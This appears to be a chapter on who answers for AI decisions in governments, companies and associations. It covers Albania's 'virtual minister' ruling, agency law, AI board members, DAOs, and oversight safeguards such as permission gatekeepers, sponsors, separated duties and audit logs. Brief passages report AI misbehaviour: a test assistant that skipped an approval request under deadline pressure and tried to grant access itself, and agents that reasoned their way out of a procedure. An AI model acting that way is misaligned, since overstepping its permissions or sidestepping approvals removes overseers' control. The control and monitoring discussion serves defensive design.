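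The case therefore doesn't show that the software was corrupt, but it weakens Rama's argument that software has no friends, because the people who build and run a system can have them. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told OCCRP that the main question was who controls the data and guarantees its integrity. Someone who could change how Diella scored bids could favour a company in every tender at once, while an ordinary bribe usually influences only one committee.

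A year after the appointment, Diella's role in tenders was still undefined. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that the team had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to EFE. EFE also reported that the government had never named a person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

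The decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, but nobody had said who would answer to a company that lost a contract because of Diella's assessment. It could be the ministry buying the goods, the procurement agency or AKSHI. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País, as reported by Digi24, that it was too early to evaluate Diella properly.

The Albanian government is already the defendant in one dispute about Diella. The actor Anila Bisha says she never agreed to let the avatar use her face and voice, and Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that she has sued.

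### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine Democratic Party members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the two decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministry and given the prime minister duties with no basis in the constitution or any statute. NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025) reported that the court sent the case to a plenary session in November 2025. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

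The court considered three possible grounds for hearing the case and found that none applied. It can review general rules, but the decrees were addressed to one person, the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the 39 members had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. It can also check whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but in its view nobody had appointed Diella to one. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force, but the court did not rule on whether they were constitutional.

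Using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, according to the announcement from Albania's Constitutional Court printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). Whoever holds the power by law remains accountable for what they do with the tool, and can't use the technology as an excuse. Radio Nacional adds that institutions need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

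The court called Diella a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. Diella also lacks the features of a ministry, such as its own organisation, assets and legal responsibility, according to a passage quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). So Diella is not legally a minister, although the government's publicity presents it as one.

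Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They thought the court should have ruled on the substance of the case, because a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they also rejected the idea that the title of minister was only image-making, since it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised.

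The majority's approach avoids a constitutional crisis over what may be a publicity stunt, and its statement on accountability should help anyone who later challenges a tender. But the majority did not answer the opposition's question about who gave the prime minister this job and on what authority. The dissenters also have a practical point, since a company that receives a rejection in a minister's name can reasonably expect that a minister made it, and would need to know the court's ruling to realise that it should look for somebody else.

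### Naming an official in advance

Canada's federal government decides who will be accountable for an automated system before it starts using the system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so it can apply to an AI adviser even if an official signs every decision. The directive assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system, or to another person named by the head of the department.

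That official must complete an impact assessment before the system goes into use and publish the results. Her other duties include testing the data for bias, giving people notice and an explanation, and telling them how to challenge a decision. The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score, and the score determines how strict the requirements are:

| Level | Likely effects on people or communities | Whose approval the system needs | Who may make the final decision |
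|---|---|---|---|
| I | Minor and soon over | No special approval | The system |
| II | Moderate and probably reversible | No special approval | The system |
| III | Serious and hard to reverse | The head of the department | A person |
| IV | Very serious and permanent | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee | A person |

If Albania had followed such a rule, somebody would have had to describe Diella's role in tenders before that role began, and a losing bidder would have known which official to write to. That official would also have had a personal reason to ask whether the specifications existed. She is in a better position than the finance officer with 400 approvals a day because she is senior enough to change how the programme uses the system.

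But the directive has weaknesses. It is an internal government policy, so a breach does not automatically make a decision invalid. Departments score their own systems and can decide that a tool falls outside the rules. A disputed example is the immigration department's Chinook, which displays visa applications in a form that officers can process quickly. The department says that Chinook organises information and makes no decisions.

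In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant argued that the Chinook software had in effect refused him a work permit. The Federal Court found that a visa officer had made the decision, using input that software had assembled. It then reviewed whether the decision was reasonable, as it would have if the officer had used paper files. This approach keeps a person answerable and gives the applicant a remedy if the reasons are poor. But the applicant learns little about how much the software's display influenced the officer. The EU's top court did examine that kind of influence when it treated SCHUFA's credit score as a decision in itself.

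An official named in advance may also have changed jobs by the time a complaint arrives. Canada attaches the duties to a post, so her successor takes them on, along with whatever testing she did or failed to do. A parliamentary committee could still call her back to explain her part, as the Robodebt commission did with officials who had left their posts long before.

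## Who answers in companies and associations

Companies and clubs are freer than councils to let someone else act for them, and the law of agency determines when they are bound by that person's actions. It covers anyone who acts for a principal, including sales staff, estate agents and company officers. Courts have begun to work out how much of it applies to software.

Suppose the rowing club gets its grant and sets up its own AI clerk to buy timber for the dock. The club's committee lets the clerk order from a local timber yard by email and tells it to spend no more than 1,200 dollars. The clerk orders 1,800 dollars' worth.

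### When the club must pay

If a volunteer had placed that order, the answer would depend on his authority. An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. The volunteer has actual authority to buy up to 1,200 dollars of timber. He has apparent authority if something the club said or did leads the yard to reasonably believe that he may act for the club. If the club has paid his larger orders before without complaint, the yard can fairly assume that this one is authorized too. The club must then pay the full 1,800 dollars, even though it had forbidden him to spend that much.

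An agent's own claim to have authority does not bind the principal. If a stranger tells the yard that he buys for the club, the club owes nothing. A yard that knows about the limit also can't claim that a larger order misled it. But a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The club might do this by keeping the timber and building with it.

Under agency law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A principal can also be liable when an agent with apparent authority misleads a customer.

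Much of this protects outsiders, who can't see what a principal has told an agent in private. That protection works well for an AI clerk too, because the yard has the same reasons to trust the order whether a person or a program wrote it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A federal statute has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A court may therefore still have to decide whether a contract made by software binds the club.

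Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld contracts made by trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, the programs exchanged ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and argued that they rested on an obvious mistake. No person had known about the trades as they happened, so the court considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit anybody's mistake. The trades therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them.

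### What a program cannot owe

Agency law fits the relationship between the club and its AI clerk much less well. A volunteer who ignored the limit might have to repay the extra 600 dollars, but the AI clerk has no money. The club could try to claim the money from the vendor, but the vendor's terms of service may limit what it pays.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that comparing AI systems to human agents misleads people about consent and loyalty as well as money. An agent has to consent to the role, which a program can't do. An agent also owes the principal undivided loyalty, whereas an AI system follows rules from the companies that train, host and adapt it as well as from the user. Removing the companies' rules would make it more loyal to the user but also more dangerous, since it would then follow illegal orders.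 In one of the paper's examples, a seller asks an estate agent to hide a crack in a house. A human agent may refuse because she could lose her licence, but that risk wouldn't stop a model without safeguards.

The paper considers a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI systems to pitch new authors' books to publishers. Human agents can appoint subagents, but a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before the agency's. The AI system can do neither, so the paper concludes that LitAI is the author's agent and is responsible for everything the system does. LitAI could still narrow its duties through its terms of service. It could also require the author to approve the system's actions, so that a mistake looks like the author's own decision.

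Other legal scholars think courts can adapt agency law. Anat Lior has proposed treating whoever uses an AI system rather like an employer, who is liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who regard AI programs as acting for human principals, would judge the programs' actions by objective standards such as reasonable care, because the programs have no intentions.

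*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that an employer is liable only for what employees do within the scope of their job. Courts decide that partly by asking whether the employee was drunk or pursuing a private aim, which makes little sense for software. But the paper proposes treating everything the system does as part of the job, so the business behind it is fully responsible. That is closer to Lior's position than their disagreement over the analogy suggests.

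Much of the dispute disappears once the club's relationship with the timber yard is separated from its relationship with the AI clerk. The timber yard should be able to treat an order from the AI clerk like one from a volunteer. But the club would be unwise to expect a volunteer's loyalty from a product just because its vendor markets it as an "agent".

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot did not use agency law. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered lower fares after a death in the family. Its chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the same answer linked to a page that excluded claims made after the journey.

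Moffatt booked two flights at the normal price and applied for the lower fare within a week of the first booking. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The defence would have been odd even if a human employee had given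 the information, because companies are regularly liable under agency law for what their staff tell customers.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, but it gave him misleading information and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but it didn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another.

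Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid 979.48 at the lower fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, 650.88 dollars, as damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

The ruling has attracted more attention than its legal weight justifies. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary (Sookman, 2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024) told fellow legal scholars in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar cases.

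Because the case was decided on negligence, a careful company may still have a defence. Suppose an airline tests its chatbot on 10,000 questions and corrects every error it finds, but the chatbot still misleads one customer. The airline could argue that it took reasonable care. Under apparent authority, that argument would be irrelevant, because the customer would only need to show that the airline had presented the chatbot as a source of its terms. Apparent authority seems the better rule for advice about a company's own prices and refunds, because the company chose the chatbot and saves on staff, while the customer has no way to test it.

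### Cases since Air Canada

A company's liability for a chatbot's false statement can depend on whether the user had reason to believe it, as a case in Georgia shows. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he didn't believe the claim or publish it. The court held that a reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact, and that Walters had not shown negligence. Moffatt, by contrast, asked a company about its own policy, and a customer has more reason to trust that kind of answer.

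Agency law is central to *Mobley v Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims continue because Mobley had alleged that the employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make it their agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

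The agent in that theory is Workday, a company with assets, not its software. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches the same solution for LitAI. If the theory succeeds, a vendor whose system rejects applicants for a customer could have to answer to people it has no contract with. But the reasoning comes from discrimination law and may not extend to a vendor whose AI clerk buys too much timber.

### Directors who rely on advice

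Inside a company, somebody may also have to answer to the shareholders for a decision that loses money. In the United States, the business judgement rule gives directors strong protection. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless a claimant overcomes that presumption, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise.

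The classic case of uninformed directors is *Smith v Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for 55 dollars a share after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk from the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, and had no written valuation. The price was well above the market price, but the Delaware Supreme Court held the directors grossly negligent because they had approved the sale without finding out what the company was worth.

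The directors had invoked section 141(e) of Delaware's company law, which fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on any other person if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care. The court refused to count Van Gorkom's talk as a report because he knew too little about the terms himself.

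AI output has no obvious place on that list. A law firm argues on Mondaq that the rule assumes human expertise and accountability, and that an AI system isn't a "person" in the required sense. Directors must therefore rely on the people who use the system and check its output. A board could argue that an AI summary in the company's files is a company record, but that would stretch the meaning of "record" if the summary contained new advice.

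Suppose a board buys a smaller rival based on an AI valuation. If the finance director has tested the sales forecast and can explain its weak points, the board is relying on her report. If she has only pasted the figure into a slide, her position is much like Van Gorkom's. Putting a person between the AI system and the board helps only if that person knows something about the valuation.

Directors rarely pay damages for this kind of failure. Soon after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, and a court can still block a deal. But a director who trusted a chatbot too readily would probably damage their reputation before they lost any money.

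In South Africa, directors can claim the protection of the business judgement rule if they took reasonably diligent steps to become informed, had no undisclosed personal financial interest, and had a rational basis for believing that the decision served the company. *AI in the boardroom* (Davison, 2026) reports the view of Elani Vogel, of the consultancy Loxton Forensics, that directors who adopt an AI system's output as their own decision risk losing that protection. They could then be personally liable under section 77 of the Companies Act.

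Unlike section 141(e), South Africa's King V code of corporate governance deals with AI explicitly. It calls for clear accountability for the effects of AI, with human oversight and a way to override the system. Vogel recommends that human experts who understand the model's limits first validate its output, and that the directors then make up their own minds. A South African judgment from 1980 supports that second step, holding that a careful director may rely on information but would not accept it blindly.

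This advice suits a large company better than a charity with five trustees and no finance department. The trustees' only realistic alternative to an unchecked AI summary may be no analysis. They could still check the most important figures against the original accounts.

### An observer and a voting member

Two investment groups have gone beyond directors' private use of AI and given a system a formal role in board meetings. In 2024 International Holding Company (IHC) of Abu Dhabi appointed Aiden Insight, a product of the technology company G42, as an AI observer on its board. According to Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Aiden is meant to follow the discussion, identify themes, and offer analysis and recommendations as the directors talk. A board observer normally has no vote, so the directors answer for every decision just as they would after hearing a consultant.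 Ospanov gives no results showing whether IHC's decisions have improved.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 as what the fund called a "digital independent member". It analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reports that its vote covers strategic, financial and governance matters.

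The label "independent" overstates SKAI's separation from the government and the fund. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected SKAI, and the prime minister chairs the board. Kazakhstan's AI ministry owns the language model behind SKAI, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), and the system runs on a supercomputer belonging to one of the fund's companies. A human director with these connections would have trouble qualifying as independent. The fund itself seems unsure whether SKAI qualifies, since Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* counts it among the eight members but not among the four independent ones.

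At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) also lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures look wrong because they show fewer contracts than producers. The account doesn't show whether the mistake was SKAI's or the press office's.

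SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The fund's digital director told reporters that SKAI gives an opinion on each item before voting, and that it had voted in favour of practically everything, as had the other members. SKAI could have changed the result of a close vote, since the board decides by simple majority and no more than six people took part in any of those meetings, but not of a vote on which the other members all agreed. Its opinions could also have influenced the other members, but its attendance and votes can't show whether they did.

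Kazakh law is a more basic obstacle because, as Ospanov points out, only a natural person (a human being) may sit on the board of a joint-stock company. The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov objects that this settles who elects the members, not who is eligible. In January 2026 the association published a reply from the financial regulator, which agreed that the appointment broke the law. The regulator added that an independent director needs professional judgement and personal responsibility, according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. Birchall reported in November 2026 that SKAI had stayed on the board as a pilot project.

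Voting by post or email creates a further difficulty, because somebody presumably has to submit SKAI's ballot for it. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Kazakh directors may not delegate their work, and Ospanov warns that a court could treat it as delegation when staff upload the papers, set up the system or sign for SKAI.

The human directors answer for their own votes, but it is unclear who answers for SKAI's. The staff who run it may have no say in what it decides, and the government that elected it is also the shareholder to whom the board is accountable. Under the provision Ospanov discusses, only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, can challenge a board decision. An outside investor is neither, so he suggests that investors ask the fund to promise in writing to compensate them if a court annuls a decision SKAI took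 part in.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Information on Compliance/Non-Compliance with the Code of Corporate Governance* suggests an easy solution. It describes only an AI-based system that the board has used since September 2025 and mentions no AI director. If the fund treated SKAI as an adviser, it could keep the analysis while leaving every vote to people who can be held responsible for it.

### When there is no company to sue

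The rowing club may not be a legal person. Many clubs are unincorporated associations, groups of people who have agreed on some rules. In England such a club can't normally make a contract in its own name, so a supplier must claim payment from the people who placed or authorised the order. In *Bradley Egg Farm v Clifford* (1943), an employee of an unincorporated poultry society damaged a farmer's hens while testing them. The Court of Appeal held the society's executive council members liable, but not its ordinary members.

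The timber yard would therefore probably pursue the committee that set up the AI clerk. If a volunteer had placed the order, the yard might also have had a claim against the volunteer, but it can't claim against software. Some American states treat a nonprofit association as a legal entity, which lets the yard sue the club itself and generally protects people who are merely members from liability. That is fairer to members, but the yard would recover little if the club owns only an old dock.

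Online communities can be harder to sue because their members may be anonymous. Anonymity is common in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote using digital tokens and which often let programs on a blockchain carry out the result. In many DAOs, members can assign their votes to a delegate. The voting program identifies the delegate by a digital key and doesn't check whether a person or an AI system is using it. An AI delegate could therefore cast thousands of votes on a payment that goes through automatically, without other members knowing that software had decided it.

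American courts have not let a DAO escape liability just because it never registered as a company. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO over an illegal trading platform. The platform's founders had handed control to the DAO and promoted the move as a way to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. A federal judge accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association and let the regulator deliver the lawsuit through the website's help chat and an online forum. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the court imposed a $643,542 penalty.

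Individual members may also have to pay. In *Samuels v Lido DAO* (2024), an investor who had lost money on the DAO's tokens sued the DAO and four of its large investors. Judge Vince Chhabria held that, on the facts alleged, the DAO could be a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. He let the claim proceed against three of the investors because they had allegedly taken part in running the DAO, and dismissed the claim against the fourth because the complaint included too little about its role. The ruling was preliminary and did not make every token holder a partner.

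Under agency law, a token holder may not avoid that risk by leaving her votes to an AI delegate. The delegate has her permission to vote and can't be liable itself, so a court could well treat its votes as hers. She might have a better defence if she had assigned her votes to somebody else's delegate and didn't know that an AI system was running it. But if courts excused members for knowing little about their delegates, members would have a reason not to find out more.

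Members can reduce the risk by creating a legal person. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021, and in 2024 it added a form of nonprofit association for groups with at least 100 members. *Agents Aren't Agents* mentions the Wyoming companies as a hint that AI systems might one day gain legal personhood. However, Wyoming recognises only the organisation as a legal person, so a supplier can sue the DAO, but not its AI delegate, for what the delegate did.

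## Arrangements that keep decisions with the group

A group can keep more control of its decisions by limiting beforehand what its AI system may see and do. By the time a court decides who pays for a mistake, the group has usually lost control of the decision. Researchers have tested only the first of the safeguards discussed here on AI systems that serve several people at once. The others come from accounting, meeting procedure and computer security, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

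### Permissions kept outside the model

Added procedures helped Anthropic's shop agent, but in the newsroom trial two agents persuaded themselves not to follow one. Arguments can't change how ordinary software applies a rule. The crudest form of software enforcement tested on Muses-Bench, a gate that dropped junior people's requests, helped one model and not the other. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) describes a more elaborate version from June 2026 and tests it on the same benchmark.

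Harness-MU stores an authority level for each user and a list of the confidential items that person may see. Before the model receives any messages, a program called the Gatekeeper looks up these entries and keeps them unchanged throughout the conversation. A model called the Mediator then writes separate instructions for each person, such as to grant a request, or to refuse politely and offer an alternative. A separate copy of the main model answers each person and receives no one else's messages. Another program, the ComplianceChecker, searches every reply for confidential text that the recipient may not see. If it finds any, it replaces the whole reply with a standard refusal.

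Suppose the rowing club's treasurer types "Chair: send me the personnel file". Her message reaches only the copy that is talking to her, and it doesn't change her stored permissions. The software still has to verify that the user is the treasurer, so the arrangement depends on a secure login.

Fan and colleagues compared four models with and without Harness-MU. The table gives the benchmark's utility score, which measures how well a model served authorised people, and the percentage of the top-ranked people's conditions that the model met when requests conflicted.

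| Model | Authorised people served, without | With | Conditions met, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.7 | 98.9 | 87.0 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.5 | 99.2 | 85.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7 | 99.1 | 58.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 25.7 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 78.1 |

All four models also scored 100 for privacy with Harness-MU, compared with 92.6 to 100 without it. This is limited evidence of better privacy, because the final check, the ComplianceChecker, blocks exactly the words that the privacy score counts as a leak. A reply that spelled out a salary in words instead of figures might get past both the check and the score. Before the final check, DeepSeek and Gemini leaked about as often as they did without Harness-MU. The improvement in serving authorised people is better evidence, since the final check played no part in it. Keeping conversations apart seems to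 have made the models much less likely to refuse people who had a right to the material.

The extra software made DeepSeek more expensive to run. An average test case took about 51 calls to the model instead of 6, and about 152,000 tokens (the word fragments that vendors charge for) instead of 30,000. Each case took less time on average, 131 seconds instead of 148, because the copies worked at the same time. Somebody also has to keep the permissions up to date, or councillors who have stood down could still read confidential papers.

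Fan and colleagues used simulated people and did not test actions such as payments. Their design also requires the system to meet every core demand of the highest-ranked users, which is impossible if seven councillors share the top rank and two of them make conflicting core demands. A council could instead give its recorded votes the top rank and put each member's own requests below them, but nobody has tested that. Because the copies answer people separately, the design suits personnel files better than advice before a vote, which members should be able to read together.

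### A person behind each agent

Many people let an AI agent use their own password. If a finance officer does this, the log lists the agent's payments under her name, and she may know nothing about them. In August 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, warned against this practice in *Back to the Future* and recommended giving each agent its own identity and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

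Vinay Thakker of the technology company KloudStax makes a similar recommendation in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). When an agent does a task for one person, he would have each request carry both identities, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do:

$$\text{allowed} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{person}}$$

The AI clerk can fetch a record for a councillor only if both of them are allowed to see it. For example, it can't fetch grant applicants' medical details for her if only the clerk has access to them, or the payroll if only she does.

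Logging an agent's identity doesn't establish who should step in when the agent misbehaves. Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' accounts, therefore requires at least one sponsor for every agent identity. Microsoft describes the sponsor as the person accountable for the agent's purpose and whether the organisation still needs it. The sponsor can disable the agent but can't change its settings, which is a technical owner's job. A user who creates an agent without naming a sponsor normally becomes its sponsor automatically.

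This takes little effort and gives people with complaints someone to write to. But an agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including groups whose members all share the role, and naming so many people would recreate the problem of many hands. If only one sponsor is named and that person leaves, the role passes to their manager, according to O'Connor, a consultant whose firm sells AI governance services. The manager may never have heard of the agent.

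O'Connor recommends testing whether the sponsor can stop the agent. The sponsor disables it during a routine task, and someone repeats the task until it fails and records how long that took. Disabling an agent stops it from getting new access passes, but existing passes may keep working for a while. Microsoft's documentation explains how sponsorship works but gives no evidence that agents with sponsors cause less harm.

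Common rules for these arrangements are still at an early stage. NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), and asked for comments on a plan for agent identity. The plan drew more than 600 responses. In October NIST published ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an organisation should be able to trace every agent to whoever launched it and withdraw its access at any time, and an agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try.

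NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Its frameworks are not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that they often influence regulators' expectations and purchasing rules. A town could therefore first encounter these principles as conditions in a software contract.

### Separate hands for advice and payment

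Accountants have long tried to keep any one person from proposing, making and recording the same payment. In Dixon, Illinois, a town of about 16,000 people, the comptroller, Rita Crundwell, controlled both the town's bank accounts and its books, and stole about 54 million dollars between 1990 and 2012. Auditors checked the books every year and missed the theft. In 2011, while Crundwell was away, the city clerk covered some of her work, asked the bank for all the town's statements and found an account she didn't recognise.

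Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, embezzled from the city for about two decades before she was caught. An AI clerk has no personal use for the money, but if one system recommends a payment, makes it and writes the only record of it, an honest mistake could go unnoticed for just as long. The Crundwell case doesn't show how many such losses dividing these duties prevents, and no study has compared AI clerks with and without that division.

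For AI agents, Thakker recommends separating the power to propose a change from the power to apply it. The grants system could then draft the payment to the rowing club, but only the finance officer could release it. This is slower, and it works only if she checks what she releases, which reviewers facing hundreds of requests rarely do. It therefore makes sense to reserve the separation for payments that are large or hard to reverse. The town also needs a limit on the weekly total as well as on each payment, because a system that may not make one payment of 1,800 dollars could otherwise make ten of 180.

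A permission can cover just one act. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which an AI assistant was supposed to file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the person in charge was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends recording exactly what the user confirmed, accepting that confirmation only once, and letting it expire if unused. If the connection drops and the assistant sends the same request again, it gets the original receipt instead of creating a second request.

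For the dock, such a permission would name the AI clerk, the finance officer, the club's account and one payment of 1,200 dollars. It would not cover a payment of 1,800 dollars, and a repeated request would not pay the club twice. According to the article, a confirmation proves nothing if the agent can click the button itself, so riskier actions should require something the agent can't supply, such as a fingerprint. The design is one practitioner's, and the employee in the article's example is invented.

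A council could set its software to release only payments that match a recorded vote. This safeguard fails if the AI clerk also writes the record, because a mistake in the minutes would then authorise the wrong payment. The chair, or another member who was present, should enter the result of the vote from their own user account.

The last part of this safeguard is a delay between the decision and the act. Some of the best evidence for it comes from online organisations known as DAOs. In April 2022 an attacker used a very short loan to gain more than two thirds of the votes in one of them, Beanstalk, then passed a proposal and emptied the fund in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars. The proposal had been public for a day, but no one had time to object between the vote and the payment.

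A delay can also do harm. In 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending platform run by its token holders, began giving away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. The members couldn't stop it immediately because any correction had to go through about a week of voting and waiting. So the delay should apply to making payments but not to stopping them. A town could hold large payments for three working days while letting the finance officer or the system's sponsor freeze them at any time. The wait would matter little for the rowing club's dock but could matter a lot to somebody who needs a hardship payment.

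### What goes on the record

Members need a way to check the minutes before they can correct them, so a council could keep the recording at least until it approves the minutes and let any member listen to the disputed part. Storage is cheap, but someone has to protect confidential discussions, and a court may demand any recording that still exists. An outsider such as the club may see the minutes only after they are approved. Keeping the recording for a fixed objection period after approval would give the club time to compare the minutes with what it heard.

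A simple way to protect the wording of decisions is to vote on the exact text. Before each vote, the chair puts the text on a screen, including the amount and any conditions, and that text goes into the minutes word for word. The AI clerk then summarises only the discussion, where a mistake is less likely to send money to the wrong place. Many councils already vote on written motions, but no published test has measured how many errors this prevents in AI-written minutes.

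Minutes don't show how a proposal reached the meeting, so the group also needs a log. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a plan for logs that trace each action to the agent and then to the person who gave it permission. A useful log of the dock grant would have four entries:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The rowing club's treasurer, for 1,800 dollars |
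| What did the AI adviser recommend? | 1,200 dollars, with the papers and the model version it used |
| Who agreed? | The council, by five votes to two |
| What happened? | The finance officer released 1,200 dollars to the account on the club's current form |

With only the last entry, an auditor could confirm the payment but not learn that the adviser had cut the request by a third.

NIST's principles call for a log that the agent can't alter and that shows any tampering. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

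$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, \text{entry}_i)$$

Here *H* is a function whose output, called a fingerprint, changes completely if even one character of the input changes. If somebody edits the March entry, its fingerprint and every later one change. A member who kept a copy of April's fingerprint can see that it no longer matches. Members can use this method to detect changes made after that copy, but not to check whether an entry was true.

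### Checking a sample

Somebody still has to compare the log with what happened, and few groups can check everything. Suppose a share *p* of actions is wrong and a member checks *n* of them at random. Each check misses an error with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 2 per cent of actions are wrong, checking 50 actions finds at least one error 64 per cent of the time. Raising that to 95 per cent takes 149 checks. At five minutes each, 50 checks take a little over four hours, the same time the town's finance officer had for approving 400 actions.

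A group that checks 50 random actions and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 6 per cent, but not that it is zero. If 5.8 per cent of actions were wrong, the group would still find no errors in such a sample about one time in twenty.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only a share *r* of them, *p* becomes *pr*. If *r* is one half, the chance of finding an error in 50 checks falls from 64 to about 40 per cent. If *r* is 13.6 per cent, the rate at which people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, the chance falls to 13 per cent. It is therefore better to check 50 actions properly than to glance at 400.

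The mathematics is well established, but its usefulness depends on what goes into the sample. A random check of 50 actions will probably miss a single disastrous payment among thousands, so someone should also check all the largest payments. The AI system should not choose the sample. The sample also should not come only from the system's list of completed actions, which leaves out applications that the system wrongly rejected or never passed on. A member can find those by picking some messages from the original inbox and following each one to its outcome.

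### The right to object

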